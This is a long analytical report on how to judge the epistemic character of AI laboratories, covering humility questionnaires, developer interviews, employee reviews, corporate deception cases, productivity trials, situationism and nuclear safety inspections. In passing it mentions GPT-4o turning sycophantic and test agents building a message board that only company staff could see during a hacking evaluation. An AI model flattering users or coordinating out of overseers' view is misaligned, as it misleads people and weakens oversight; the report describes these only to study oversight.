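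People also judge themselves by different standards. Meyer cites a statement from a humility questionnaire, "I enjoy reading about the ideas of different cultures", and suggests that anthropologists would hold themselves to a higher standard than mathematicians before agreeing. The same could happen with two laboratories, Ash and Cedar. An engineer who reads only thirty transcripts may call herself careless at Ash, where colleagues reread hundreds, while an engineer at Cedar who reads three may think himself unusually thorough. If both answer a questionnaire honestly, Cedar will score higher.

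The statement about different cultures comes from a 23-statement questionnaire that Mark Alfano and six co-authors published in 2017. It covers open-mindedness, intellectual modesty, engagement (wanting to look into things one does not yet understand) and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). Meyer (2019), in *Fake News, Conspiracy, and Intellectual Vice*, used it in an experiment and reported high internal reliability, which means that people answered related statements consistently. Consistent answers can still be wrong, because a vain person may overrate himself on every related statement. Meyer cautions that these four qualities are only some of the intellectual virtues.

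In a second version of the questionnaire, people rate somebody they know. Alfano and his co-authors found that self-ratings and ratings by others were positively correlated, which suggests that people can at least partly judge their own humility. According to Meyer and colleagues, another team found only a weak correlation that could have been due to chance. That team argued that self-ratings may be better than ratings by others at predicting how well people handle knowledge. So nobody has shown that an assessor should always prefer colleagues' ratings to self-ratings.

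Colleagues can still report things a person doesn't notice about himself or won't admit, such as how he reacts when a junior tester contradicts him. Averaging ratings from several colleagues also helps, because their likes and dislikes partly cancel out. Suppose only 30 per cent of the variation in one colleague's ratings reflects differences between the people she rates, and the rest reflects her own moods and friendships. If five such colleagues rate each person independently, about 68 per cent of the variation in their average ratings will reflect differences between the people rated (5 × 0.3 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.3)).

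Averaging ratings cannot remove an error that all the raters share. Everyone at Cedar has learned that closing a query unread is normal, so five colleagues may sincerely agree that the worst offender is conscientious. Engineers who have moved from Cedar to Birch would be better raters because they have seen odd results handled in two ways, as would people in other teams who have had to rely on the offender's conclusions. An assessor might ask them about conduct, for example "The last time you reported a strange output to him, did he read the transcript?" This leaves less room for differing standards than asking whether he is humble.

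All these findings come from people who had little to gain by lying. If a regulator attached consequences to the scores, engineers could easily tell that they should disagree with "I tend to make decisions based on my gut feeling". These questionnaires are better suited to a laboratory that wants to learn about itself and promises never to use anyone's answers against them.

### Interviews with people who build AI

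In an interview, a developer can explain what happened and why, and the interviewer can ask follow-up questions. *The ethical wisdom of AI developers* (Griffin, Green and Welie, 2024) is based on interviews of about 45 minutes with 40 developers from around the world. Tricia Griffin conducted them between February and October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. She found the participants on LinkedIn and guaranteed them anonymity, and most spoke to her outside working hours. The interviews were about ethics rather than how developers investigate their models, but several of the stories are about people who had found something wrong with a model and could not get anyone to look into it.

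One developer worked on a bank's model for deciding how much credit to give people with no credit history. The developer noticed that it lent much less to women than to men and told a manager, who answered "it is what it is". Another developer said that nobody takes an ethical concern seriously without proof, and that nobody can get proof without access to the product, which the company restricts. Someone who knew what a project needed said that the company's deadlines had changed the aim to working out how to "make this look good on paper and still release it on time".

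Of the 40 developers, 27 had been unsure of the right thing to do with a dataset or model at some point in the previous five years. Griffin asked where they had gone for help, or where they would go. Fifteen named colleagues or team members, eleven named their managers and nine said there was nowhere to go. Nobody mentioned consulting an ethics code, though nearly a hundred exist for AI. Four participants had known what they ought to do but had been unable to do it, and three left their team or company as a result.

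Griffin did not ask what got in the way of good judgment, but participants often told her. They most often mentioned incentives that favour a company's profits and reputation. One said that often the only thing that really mattered was whether a decision could make the company look bad in the press. Participants also complained of pressure to release products quickly and of a narrow outlook. Getting a system to work at all took up most of their attention, and some of their colleagues believed that a model simply reproduces the truth in its data. Griffin and her co-authors conclude that developers want to act well but lack skill in handling the ethical problems of their own field, and recommend working such problems into ordinary courses and daily practice.

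Haste and bad incentives also seem to keep Cedar's engineers from opening the grading script, but the interviews are weak evidence about epistemic vice. People who volunteer to talk about ethics are probably more troubled by it than their colleagues are, and only seven of the 40 worked in the technology industry. The participants also agreed not to discuss particular projects or companies, which protected them but means that nobody can identify the employers that had the problem or hear the manager's side. The bank's manager may have had a good reason that the developer never learned.

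A more recent study, *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), comes closer to evaluation. It draws on interviews with 19 people who evaluate products built on language models, including researchers, designers, software engineers and two marketing professionals. Their employers ranged from start-ups to some of the largest American companies. However, the researchers deliberately chose people who adapt existing models through written instructions and product design, rather than people who train them. People who adapt models depend on a laboratory's own tests and can seldom see how it ran them.

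An interviewer could ask each engineer separately to describe the last result that nobody could explain and what happened to it. If fifteen engineers all blamed the grader, that would be informative, particularly if none of them could say how anyone knew. The interviewer could then look up those results in the company's records, so that the finding would not depend on the engineers' candour.

Laboratories could also ask staff about the model instead of about themselves. Before each release, a company might ask thirty engineers to estimate anonymously how likely it is that users will report a serious fault within a month. The testers who were uneasy about GPT-4o might have been able to give such an estimate. If the typical answer were 40 per cent but the release file listed no significant concerns, the board would have reason to ask why. The company could also check the estimates against what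 users later reported, which it can't do with employees' ratings of their own humility. But engineers who own shares or are tired of a project have reasons to be optimistic, and the whole group may share a wrong assumption about what users will do.

### What employees write about their companies

Meyer's study of the words employees use about their companies resembles the way psychologists arrived at the "big five" personality traits, such as extroversion and conscientiousness. The psychologists assumed that ordinary language contains a word for every important difference between people. They collected thousands of these words, asked people to rate themselves or others on them, and used factor analysis to see which words went together.

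Meyer used 1.3 million reviews of 868 American companies from Glassdoor, a website where people anonymously review their current or former employers. The reviews date from 2008 to 2020, and each company had at least 100. He analyzed only the sections where reviewers described the disadvantages of working there.

1. He extracted every adjective that occurred at least once in 10,000 reviews, which gave him 960.
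2. He and two other researchers independently marked the negative adjectives that people regularly use to describe how an organization handles information. They agreed fairly well (0.71 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce) and ended up with 82.
3. He expanded each adjective into a cluster by adding the five words closest to it in meaning. To find them he trained a program on the reviews themselves, so that it learned how employees use words. It placed "political" near "bureaucratic" and recognised several misspellings of the latter.
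4. He counted how often the words in each cluster occurred in the reviews of each company. The result was a table with 868 rows and 82 columns.
5. He applied factor analysis to the table, discarding clusters that fitted no factor well or fitted more than one. After three rounds, 31 clusters remained in six factors, which captured 69 per cent of the variation between companies.
6. He read several hundred sentences containing the words and gave each factor a name and a definition.

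(An earlier, non-technical summary in the article gives 71 adjectives and seven factors, but the analysis itself uses 82 and six.)

| Vice | What Meyer means by it | Some of the words | Invented example from a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | People lack the competence to do their jobs well. | inept, clueless, unqualified | Evaluators cannot tell a broken grader from a broken model. |
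| Unreliability | The company has no dependable way to produce, share or store knowledge. | disorganized, chaotic, sloppy | Nobody can find the test logs from the last release. |
| Fragmentation | The company's structure, or relations between departments, block knowledge. | bureaucratic, hierarchical, political | The browsing team and the memory team never compare results. |
| Ambiguity | Unclear or conflicting roles get in the way of knowledge. | vague, conflicting, contradictory | Nobody knows who may pause an evaluation. |
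| Complexity | Complicated processes get in the way of knowledge. | convoluted, confusing, complicated | An engineer needs four approvals to report an odd output. |
| Dishonesty | The company tends to lie, deceive or mislead. | deceptive, manipulative, untrustworthy | Managers remove the worst result from the published report. |

Philosophers had already discussed vices similar to incompetence and dishonesty, but had noticed the other four only in part or not at all. Reviewers who complained of unreliability, fragmentation or complexity mostly blamed systems and structures rather than anyone's motives, which is how a reliabilist would describe a fault. Meyer thinks only a group can be fragmented or complex in his sense.

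Insouciance, hubris and injustice did not appear as separate factors. Perhaps they are rare in companies, or rare but especially destructive. Employees may also fail to notice them. If everybody at Cedar thinks unread queries are normal, nobody will complain about them on Glassdoor. Injustice could also be missing because Meyer compared companies with one another, and an injustice that affects only some employees may make little difference to a company's total.

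Glassdoor invites negative comments, and some reviewers resent their employers. The site tries to remove suspicious accounts but does not systematically check whether reviewers worked for the company. Resentment distorts the results mainly when one company has more of it than others, because factor analysis uses the differences between companies. For example, suppose that two of a laboratory's 200 reviews call its managers clueless. If the laboratory then dismisses part of its staff and ten of them write reviews that use the word, the rate rises from 1 per cent to nearly 6 per cent, even though the managers' knowledge has not changed.

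Resentment probably distorts the scores for incompetence and dishonesty most. Only those two word groups contain obviously moral words, such as "lazy", "disrespectful" and "unethical", which people who feel mistreated tend to use. A former employee is less likely to call a company "matrixed", a fragmentation word, out of spite. An assessor should therefore treat a high score for fragmentation as better evidence than an equally high score for dishonesty.

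The three researchers' choice of words also limited what Meyer could find. All three specialise in how organizations handle knowledge, so they may have agreed more than a mixed group would have. They each discarded "stressful", reasonably, since stress is not a way of handling information. But an engineer at Cedar might well use that word for a workplace where the release date leaves no time to read a transcript. Counting adjectives also misses complaints that contain none, such as "nobody here reads the failures". Meyer accepts that he had some discretion in naming the factors. For example, he chose the word "fragmentation" for what employees called bureaucratic or political.

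The third step raises a less obvious problem, because different clusters can contain the same words. The factor for unreliability consists of six clusters of six words each, but the article lists only 19 different words for those 36 places. If "disorganized" counts towards the total for "chaotic" and vice versa, the two totals will rise and fall together whatever employees think. So part of the tidy grouping comes from how Meyer built the clusters. The figure of 69 per cent also describes only the 31 clusters left after he removed the 51 that fitted badly. These points don't make the six vices implausible, but they weaken the claim that companies differ in exactly these six ways.

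Meyer does not name the companies or test whether those with high scores made worse decisions. A score for an AI laboratory would also be unstable. The most common of the 82 clusters occurred about 18,800 times in 1.3 million reviews and the rarest about 840 times. A laboratory with 200 reviews could expect about three mentions of the most common cluster and usually none of the rarest, so one long review could change its profile. Many of the reviewers would work in sales or recruitment and know nothing about how the company tests its models. Those who do know could not say much, since Glassdoor removes reviews that reveal confidential information.

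A laboratory could avoid several of these problems by applying the method to its own documents. Engineers write many comments when they close queries, and these comments concern the right subject and are not meant to punish an employer. If the share of queries closed with "known issue" or "grader error" doubled from one release to the next while the average comment became shorter, a manager would have a reason to read some of the transcripts. Staff who learned that comment length was being measured would write longer comments, so the manager would still have to read transcripts even if the comments had not become shorter.

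### The records of punished companies

Employees may not know that their company misleads outsiders, or may not say so. In *Harming by Deceit*, Meyer and Choo (2023) instead used public records of misconduct from Violation Tracker, a database of almost half a million cases that American federal agencies and the Justice Department have resolved since 2000. They took the ten cases with the largest penalties from each of the database's eight types of offence. These 80 cases account for $236 billion, or 35 per cent of all penalties in the database. Two assistants classified each case using settlements, court orders and official press releases, and the researchers reviewed their work.

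They were looking for epistemic malevolence, which they define narrowly. The company must deceive people, those people must then make decisions that cause material harm, and the deception must come from a lasting disposition. Merrill Lynch qualifies because it told investors that the borrowers behind its mortgage securities were likely to repay, although its own checks had found serious defects in as many as 55 per cent of the loans in one pool. Investors bought the securities and lost billions. American Electric Power emitted too much pollution and then tried to mislead regulators about it. It does not qualify because no deceived person's decision caused the pollution.

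Meyer and Choo found acts of epistemic malevolence in 48 of the 80 cases and distinguished two strategies. In nine cases, the company sowed doubt about evidence that outsiders already had. Purdue Pharma obscured the risks of opioids although independent studies had shown they were addictive. In the other 39, the company exploited the trust of people who had only the information it gave them. Toyota knew that some of its cars could accelerate unintentionally and concealed this from its customers. Volkswagen went further and fitted its diesel cars with devices that reduced emissions only during official tests, which let it control even the regulators' own measurements.

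Meyer and Choo stress that the figure of 60 per cent cannot be generalised to all companies. They chose the most heavily punished cases, and prosecutors prefer cases in which they can show intent. The sources may also make a company look more calculating than it was, because the agencies wrote them to justify penalties.

The evidence for a lasting disposition is weaker still. Meyer and Choo counted misconduct as part of a company's culture if several people had taken part over an extended period, and they also checked whether the company had been punished more than once for the same category of misconduct. Both were true in 45 of the 48 cases. But nearly every company in the sample was a repeat offender, and the companies that receive the largest penalties tend to be very large. A bank with 200,000 employees has many more chances to offend twice than a firm with 200, even if its staff are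 equally honest. To find out whether repeated misconduct reflects a company's character, someone would have to compare these companies with others of the same size that agencies had not punished.

Cedar would easily pass this test because it doesn't know about the lethal dose and so deceives nobody on purpose. The method detects companies that hide what they know, but would overlook companies that avoid finding out. It also works only after an agency has investigated and punished somebody, which may be years after a model's release.

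The distinction between the two strategies is more useful for watching AI developers, because each strategy would need a different kind of oversight. Regulators can support independent researchers when a company sows doubt, but when it exploits trust, those researchers have nothing to study and regulators need access to the company's information. Meyer and Choo suspect, on anecdotal evidence, that exploiting trust is becoming more common as regulators turn to technology companies. They mention the whistleblower Frances Haugen's 2021 allegation that Meta had hidden internal research showing that some of its services could be dangerous for children.

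AI companies are in both situations at once. Anyone can question a released model, so outsiders did not need OpenAI's help to discover that GPT-4o had become sycophantic. But only OpenAI's staff could see the message board that its test agents had built. Nothing suggests that the staff hid it to deceive anyone, but an outsider who had asked OpenAI in June 2026 whether its evaluations were under control could not have checked the answer without reading the company's logs.

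## Experiments on overconfidence and on character versus situation

An outsider with full access to OpenAI's logs for June 2026 would still have to guess why its staff let the evaluation run. They may have been overconfident people, or ordinary people with too little time. Records seldom show which explanation is right, because companies differ in both their staff and their circumstances. Experimenters can ask people for a prediction and then measure what happens, or put similar people in different circumstances and compare their behavior.

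### Sixteen developers and their AI tools

By early 2025 many programmers believed that AI tools made them much faster. METR tested this belief in a randomized trial. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects that they had already worked on for an average of five years.

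Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided for each of the 246 tasks whether the developer could use AI. The tasks took about two hours on average. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with the Claude models of the time.

METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts, some of them from leading AI laboratories, to predict the result. The table shows their predictions for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

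| Source of the estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists, before the trial | 61 |
| Machine learning experts, before the trial | 62 |
| The 16 developers, before the trial | 76 |
| The 16 developers, after the trial | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The developers were slower with AI but still thought at the end that it had made them faster. The measured slowdown of 19 per cent is uncertain (the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 per cent), but even the lower end is far from what anyone predicted. The experts knew how the trial worked and could earn up to $50, or in some cases $100, for an accurate guess.

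The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual time, so they could tell long tasks from short ones fairly well. But they misjudged the effect of AI, which was much harder to see because each developer completed only about 15 tasks, roughly half of them with AI, and never did the same task both ways.

This is closest to what Moore and Healy call overestimation, except that the developers overrated a tool as well as themselves. The mistake is hard to call a vice, because they had little chance to notice it.

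Programmers can also see only part of the work. In October 2026 TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reported on research by Fiona Chen and James Stratton at Harvard, who found that developers with AI produced 30 per cent more code but that their companies did not finish significantly more software. The average review of new code lengthened from about 7 days to 10.5. A programmer in such a company sees the additional code being written, but her colleagues do the extra reviewing.

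### Why the slowdown may be out of date

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they don't trust its results. Tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and 4 per cent less for the 47 newcomers. Both confidence intervals include zero.

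The true time saving is probably larger. By then many developers refused to do half of their work without AI, so the keenest users didn't take part. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Of the developers who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

Holding back tasks can have a large effect on a trial's result. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI cuts 30 of them to half an hour and doesn't help with the other 70, so it saves 45 of 200 hours, or 22.5 per cent. If she keeps those 30 tasks out of the trial, the measured saving will be zero.

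The first trial may have had the same fault. One of its 16 developers wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he had not submitted tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. He could believe that AI had slowed him down a few months earlier, but found this much harder to believe of newer models, and he thought it would be a mistake to cite the result three months later. METR (2026) judged in February that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, though its data were only very weak evidence of how much.

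The slowdown therefore applies to experienced developers working on large projects with the tools of early 2025. The gap between what the developers believed and what was measured comes from a sample of 16 people, but it is less dated, because holding back tasks can't explain why the developers misjudged the tasks they submitted.

Overconfidence matters to AI laboratories because they ask their staff how much AI helps them. METR (2026) notes that Anthropic's published reports on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 included surveys of fewer than 20 people, and that its report on Claude Mythos used a Slack poll of 130 people. METR ran its own survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more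 questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

METR's employees claimed the smallest gains of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that these employees knew about the 2025 trial and had corrected for it. That would fit the idea that people who want to be right benefit from information about their errors. But METR also allows that its staff may have overcorrected, or may do work that AI helps with less.

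### Errors in the other direction

People do not always overrate AI. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes an early trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, in which programmers had to build a simple web server as fast as they could. Becker and colleagues put the gain from Copilot at 56 per cent. According to *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), participants in a controlled Copilot experiment underestimated how much the tool had helped them.

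In both trials the developers seem to have relied on their expectations when judging how much AI had helped, as Moore and Healy's theory predicts. They thought it had helped a good deal, which was an overestimate when it had hindered them and an underestimate when it had helped enormously. Two trials with different people and tasks can't establish this pattern, but it would explain the evidence better than a general tendency to overrate AI.

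Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* notes that both experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, did so on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

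The institute collected the forecasts in 2022 and checked them in 2025. On MATH, the experts gave the result that models achieved about a 21 per cent chance, and the superforecasters gave it about 9 per cent. Neither figure is an error by itself, but the forecasts for all three benchmarks were too low, probably for a common reason, such as underestimating how fast companies would scale up their models. The superforecasters had a better general record than the experts but did worse on these forecasts.

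A laboratory could make both mistakes at once. It could trust its automated graders too much because it overrates its current AI tools, and prepare safeguards too late because it underrates its next model. Managers who heard only that the laboratory was "overconfident" would not know which mistake to correct, and telling staff to expect less of AI would make the second one worse.

None of these forecasters was examining a model they had built. The 16 developers maintained open-source software, and the machine learning experts were predicting other people's working speed. An AI company's staff might judge their own model more accurately because they know it well, or less accurately because they want to release it.

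### The situationist challenge

A team may also misjudge a model because of the conditions it works in. Situationists think this is how most conduct should be understood, and some of them have used the idea against virtue epistemology. The abstract of *Expanding The Situationist Challenge To Responsibilist Virtue Epistemology* (2012), by Mark Alfano, gives three claims that cannot all be true:

1. Many people know quite a lot.
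2. Knowledge is true belief that people acquire and keep by exercising intellectual virtue.
3. Most people don't have the intellectual virtues that responsibilists describe.

Anyone who accepts two of these claims has to reject the other. Philosophers care about the second because it defines knowledge, but an assessor of AI companies can ignore it and focus on the third. If hardly anybody is reliably conscientious, she may be looking for a trait that the people she assesses don't have.

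Olin and Doris (2014), in *Vicious minds*, similarly argue that trivial changes in context cause unsettling changes in how well people think. They direct this argument at both reliabilists and responsibilists. Doris and Amaya (2018), in *Epistemic Situationism*, describe the challenge as the claim that perception and memory are less reliable, and traits such as conscientiousness and open-mindedness less robust, than virtue epistemologists have supposed. Situationists of this kind don't deny that people have traits, only that those traits are stable enough across situations to count as virtues.

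In one of the most famous experiments in this debate, a 1973 study of kindness, the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson asked 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk. About half were to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help a man whom robbers have beaten, and the rest about jobs for seminary graduates. The experimenter told some students that they were already late, some that an assistant was ready for them, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning, who was working for the experimenters.

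Of the students with time to spare, 63 per cent offered the man some kind of help, compared with 45 per cent of those whose assistant was ready and only 10 per cent of those who were late. Students who were about to talk about the Good Samaritan helped more often than the others (53 against 29 per cent), but with so few students that difference could easily be due to chance. Darley and Batson had also given the students questionnaires about their religious outlook, and the answers did not predict who would stop.

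Only about ten students were in the late group, so the exact figures mean little. The late students also had a reason to hurry, since somebody was waiting for them, and some may have felt torn rather than indifferent. But a release date puts similar pressure on engineers. An engineer who hears that the launch meeting has already started may skip a strange transcript that she would have read on a quiet afternoon.

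Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s are more relevant to inquiry. A student had to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after several other people in the room, all Asch's accomplices, had confidently given the same wrong answer. Students rarely made a mistake on their own, but in the group they gave the wrong answer about a third of the time. When one accomplice gave the right answer, they conformed far less often. Many of them probably knew the right answer but were unwilling to say it, and when employees at a company do this, the effect is much the same as if they didn't know.

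Both experiments used students, who faced strangers and a task they would never repeat. Engineers have years of practice and know their colleagues, which might make them steadier or make it harder for them to disagree.

### Replies to the situationists

Alfano had pressed the situationist case himself, but he later withdrew part of it in *A plague on both your houses*. He had been most troubled by experiments in which a smell, a word flashed on a screen or the order of some questions changed what people did, because such things give people no reason to act differently. When large groups of psychologists repeated such experiments, many of the effects shrank or disappeared. He criticises situationists for relying on these studies, and defenders of virtue for failing to point out how weak they were.

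He still thinks circumstances matter a great deal. He cites research in which eight features of situations accounted for between 24 and 74 per cent of the variation in people's behaviour, and the five main personality traits for between 3 and 18 per cent. The eight features include whether there is a job to do, whether someone might be blamed, and whether someone could be deceived. Unlike a smell, these features give people reasons to act, good or bad, so a person of good character could learn to respond to them well.

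A trait that explains little of how someone acts on one occasion can explain much more of their average behaviour over many. The psychologist William Fleeson has found that people's behaviour follows fairly predictable patterns, though Alfano thinks these mostly fall short of full virtues or vices. Suppose 10 per cent of the variation in how engineers handle a single odd result comes from lasting differences between them, and the rest from the circumstances of the day. The lasting differences would then account for about 36 per cent of the variation in their averages over five results (5 × 0.1 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.1)), and about 82 per cent over forty. This is another reason to read several years of records before calling anyone careless.

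The calculation assumes that the circumstances change from one result to the next. At Cedar the same manager sets the same sort of release date every time, so the pressure will not average out. Forty unread queries may therefore be very weak evidence about the engineers who closed them, but they are good evidence about Cedar, because the company created the circumstances. So situationism threatens judgments about companies less than it threatens judgments about people, at least on the functionalist view. But if every laboratory is rushing because its rivals are, as David Robinson's remarks about the industry suggest, the same challenge applies to judgments about companies.

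Ernest Sosa replies that virtue theory should be corrected rather than rejected. According to Doris and Amaya, he compares a virtue to competence at driving, which bad weather or heavy traffic can upset. People are worse drivers than they think, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody can drive. Doris and Amaya largely accept this, but they doubt that such a fragile competence can do everything people want of a virtue, such as giving them something to aspire to. They also ask whether someone deserves credit for a success that depended on conditions she did not choose and did not know she needed.

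They do grant that the idea of a competent driver is good enough for setting insurance premiums. A regulator deciding which laboratory to inspect first is in the same position as an insurer. She wants to know who is more likely to miss a fault under ordinary pressure, and it doesn't matter to her whether their care is admirable.

People can also earn some of the credit that Doris and Amaya question by arranging their own conditions. An engineer who knows that she misreads transcripts after ten hours at work can refuse to close queries late in a shift. Noticing this limitation and acting on it is intellectual humility, even if her eyesight and patience are no better than her colleague's. Circumstances will influence this choice too, as situationists can point out, but she can make it once, on a calm morning, and it will protect her on many nights when she is tired. A company has even more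 control over these conditions, since it can decide how long the shifts are.

A company may arrange good conditions without anyone in it becoming more virtuous. In an earlier book, *Character as Moral Fiction*, Alfano proposed "moral technology". According to a review of the book, this can lead most people to act in accordance with the virtues, though not out of virtue.

### Registered reports

Psychologists have tried something similar in their own research. Journals normally decide whether to publish a study after seeing its results, and both editors and authors have preferred studies that confirm a hypothesis. Researchers therefore leave disappointing results unpublished, or try different analyses until one supports the hypothesis. With a registered report, the journal reviews the question and method before anyone collects data. If it accepts the plan, it promises to publish the study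 whatever the results.

In a 2021 paper, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis was confirmed in 96 per cent of the ordinary articles and 44 per cent of the registered reports.

The 96 per cent is hard to believe as a measure of how often psychologists are right. If half of their hypotheses were true, and their studies found an effect 80 per cent of the time when the hypothesis was true and 5 per cent of the time when it was false, about 42 per cent of tests would succeed (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05). To get 96 per cent honestly, almost all of their hypotheses would have to be true, and their studies would have to miss almost no effects.

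Researchers chose their own format, so the comparison was not an experiment. Registered reports were often replications, which people may undertake because they doubt the earlier result, but about half of the hypotheses in registered reports of new studies failed too. The first psychologists to choose the new format may also have been unusually conscientious, in which case character would explain part of the difference. Still, two groups from the same profession seem unlikely to have differed enough in honesty or care to produce a gap of 52 percentage points, so much of it probably came from the procedure.

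An AI laboratory could adopt a version of this. Before testing a model, the team would write down how many runs it will do, what score would delay the release, and how it will grade the answers. It would then publish the result, whatever it was. A team that had committed to one run could not quietly repeat the test until the model passed on the fifth run. The psychologists' figures don't show how much this would change, since an engineer's career depends more on shipping products than on publishing. The plan also would not help with findings that nobody planned to look for. Fir's engineer, who wondered about 212 odd remarks in transcripts that had passed, was not testing any hypothesis.

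### Whether procedure does the work

If a change of procedure can alter results this much, a character-based standard is largely a standard for procedures. A regulator who knows that a procedure prevents a particular failure should require it, and does not need to decide whether the company is humble. Functionalists about company character would not object to this.

Existing procedures don't cover every decision, though. Someone still has to notice that a method is producing comfortable answers, propose a less comfortable method, and keep using it when that becomes difficult. Psychologists could have invented registered reports decades earlier, and most of their articles still don't use them.

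Following a voluntary procedure is therefore evidence of character in a way that following a compulsory one is not. If 80 per cent of careful laboratories and 20 per cent of careless ones would choose to register their evaluations, an assessor who starts out 50 per cent confident that a laboratory is careful should become 80 per cent confident when she learns that it has registered. Once the law requires registration, every laboratory registers, and she learns nothing about character from it. The law may still be worth having, because careless laboratories will test their models better. But the assessor will need other evidence of character, such as what a laboratory does when a registered test goes well but a tester is uneasy.

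A large laboratory could measure how much its staff's care depends on circumstances. It might plant a strange transcript among the results of each of its twenty evaluation teams, tell ten randomly chosen teams that the release is tomorrow and the others that it is a month away, and record which teams open the transcript. It would then repeat this several times with new transcripts and reshuffled deadlines. If the same few teams looked whatever the deadline, the laboratory would have found a lasting difference between teams, and could ask what those few do differently. If nearly every team looked when it had a month and hardly any did when it had a day, the laboratory should change its release schedule. Staff would eventually find out that some transcripts were planted and start reading all of them more carefully. This would improve the testing, but the experiment would no longer measure how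 staff normally behave.

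## Inspecting and auditing how a developer investigates

Regulators can't easily test a developer's teams with planted transcripts and reshuffled deadlines, as the developer itself can, so they have to judge its habits from what its staff say, write and do. Officials in other industries have experience with this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects the safety culture of nuclear power plants, the Dutch central bank watches how bank directors talk to one another, and Australian prosecutors can use a company's culture to help convict it of a crime.

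### A questioning attitude

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had corroded almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors* explains that the agency then strengthened its inspections, and that since 2006 inspectors have had guidance on assessing a plant's safety culture.

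The NRC's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* lists traits that the Commission expects of anyone who handles nuclear materials. One is a "questioning attitude", which means that people "avoid complacency and continually challenge existing conditions and activities" to find discrepancies that might lead to mistakes. Cedar's engineers lack this attitude, since they close queries unread. The NRC's *Safety Culture Trait Talk* defines a trait as a pattern of thinking, feeling and behaving that emphasizes safety, particularly when safety conflicts with production, the schedule or the effort of doing a job properly. Most virtue epistemologists would recognise this as a description of character, though its aim is safety and knowledge is only a means to it.

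These traits are expectations, so a plant does not break the law just because its staff lack curiosity. According to the brochure, the NRC did not develop them for use in inspections. Inspectors do use a closely related list, mainly when a plant is already performing poorly. The NRC sorts plants into five columns based on measured performance and the seriousness of inspection findings. Column 1 plants get routine inspections. If a plant falls to Column 4, a team may assess its whole safety culture.

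An April 2025 version of the NRC's inspection manual describes the procedure. The team first reads the plant's own investigations, a year of management meeting minutes, a sample of performance reviews and the terms of managers' bonuses. Then it interviews staff, holds discussions with randomly chosen groups, and watches people at work. The team must examine each trait by at least two methods, and at least two assessors must collect information independently. Agreement between methods counts as evidence that a finding is valid, and agreement between assessors as evidence that it is reliable.

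Assessors can easily count some of the evidence, such as how often supervisors mention deadlines in conversation compared with how often they mention safety. Under the manual, they should ignore low morale unless it contributes significantly to a weak safety culture. This sensibly guards against the resentment that distorts employees' online reviews.

Many of the sample questions would suit an AI laboratory with hardly any changes. Assessors can ask whether problems take longer to resolve than they did a year ago, whether a supervisor has ever stopped someone from reporting a problem, and whether staff keep lists of problems outside the official system. They can also ask whether anyone has refused overtime because of tiredness, and how the supervisor responded. That question would be relevant to Birch's engineer, who was fourteen hours into her shift.

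The manual also describes good decisions as those in which people proceed only after determining that an action is safe, instead of stopping only after determining that it is unsafe. When OpenAI's on-call staff advised on 27 June that the hacking evaluation did not have to stop, they seem to have asked what would justify stopping, whereas an inspector would have wanted to know what justified continuing.

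### Whether the nuclear inspections work

The NRC's *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* (2023), which examined data from 2007 to 2021, found that the agency's oversight of safety culture became more effective as plants got worse. At Column 4 plants, where performance had declined, assessors were very good at identifying the contributing causes. At plants in the first two columns, inspectors could spot possible weaknesses but sometimes failed to get the company to act before its performance fell. The finding that the program is weaker at early warning is more credible than the favorable one, because the reviewers were NRC employees judging an NRC program and because a decline is easier to explain after it has happened. Early warning is also what a regulator of AI companies would most want.

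The NRC's main tool for early warning is a set of 23 labels. Inspectors can attach one to a fault they find at a plant to show what contributed most, such as poor problem-solving. Since 2015, six findings with the same label within a year have counted as a "theme"; the threshold had been four. A theme must last for three consecutive assessment periods before the NRC can declare a formal issue. The agency has declared only two such issues since the change, according to its *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025). Under the old threshold there would have been 89 themes, about half of them lasting only one period.

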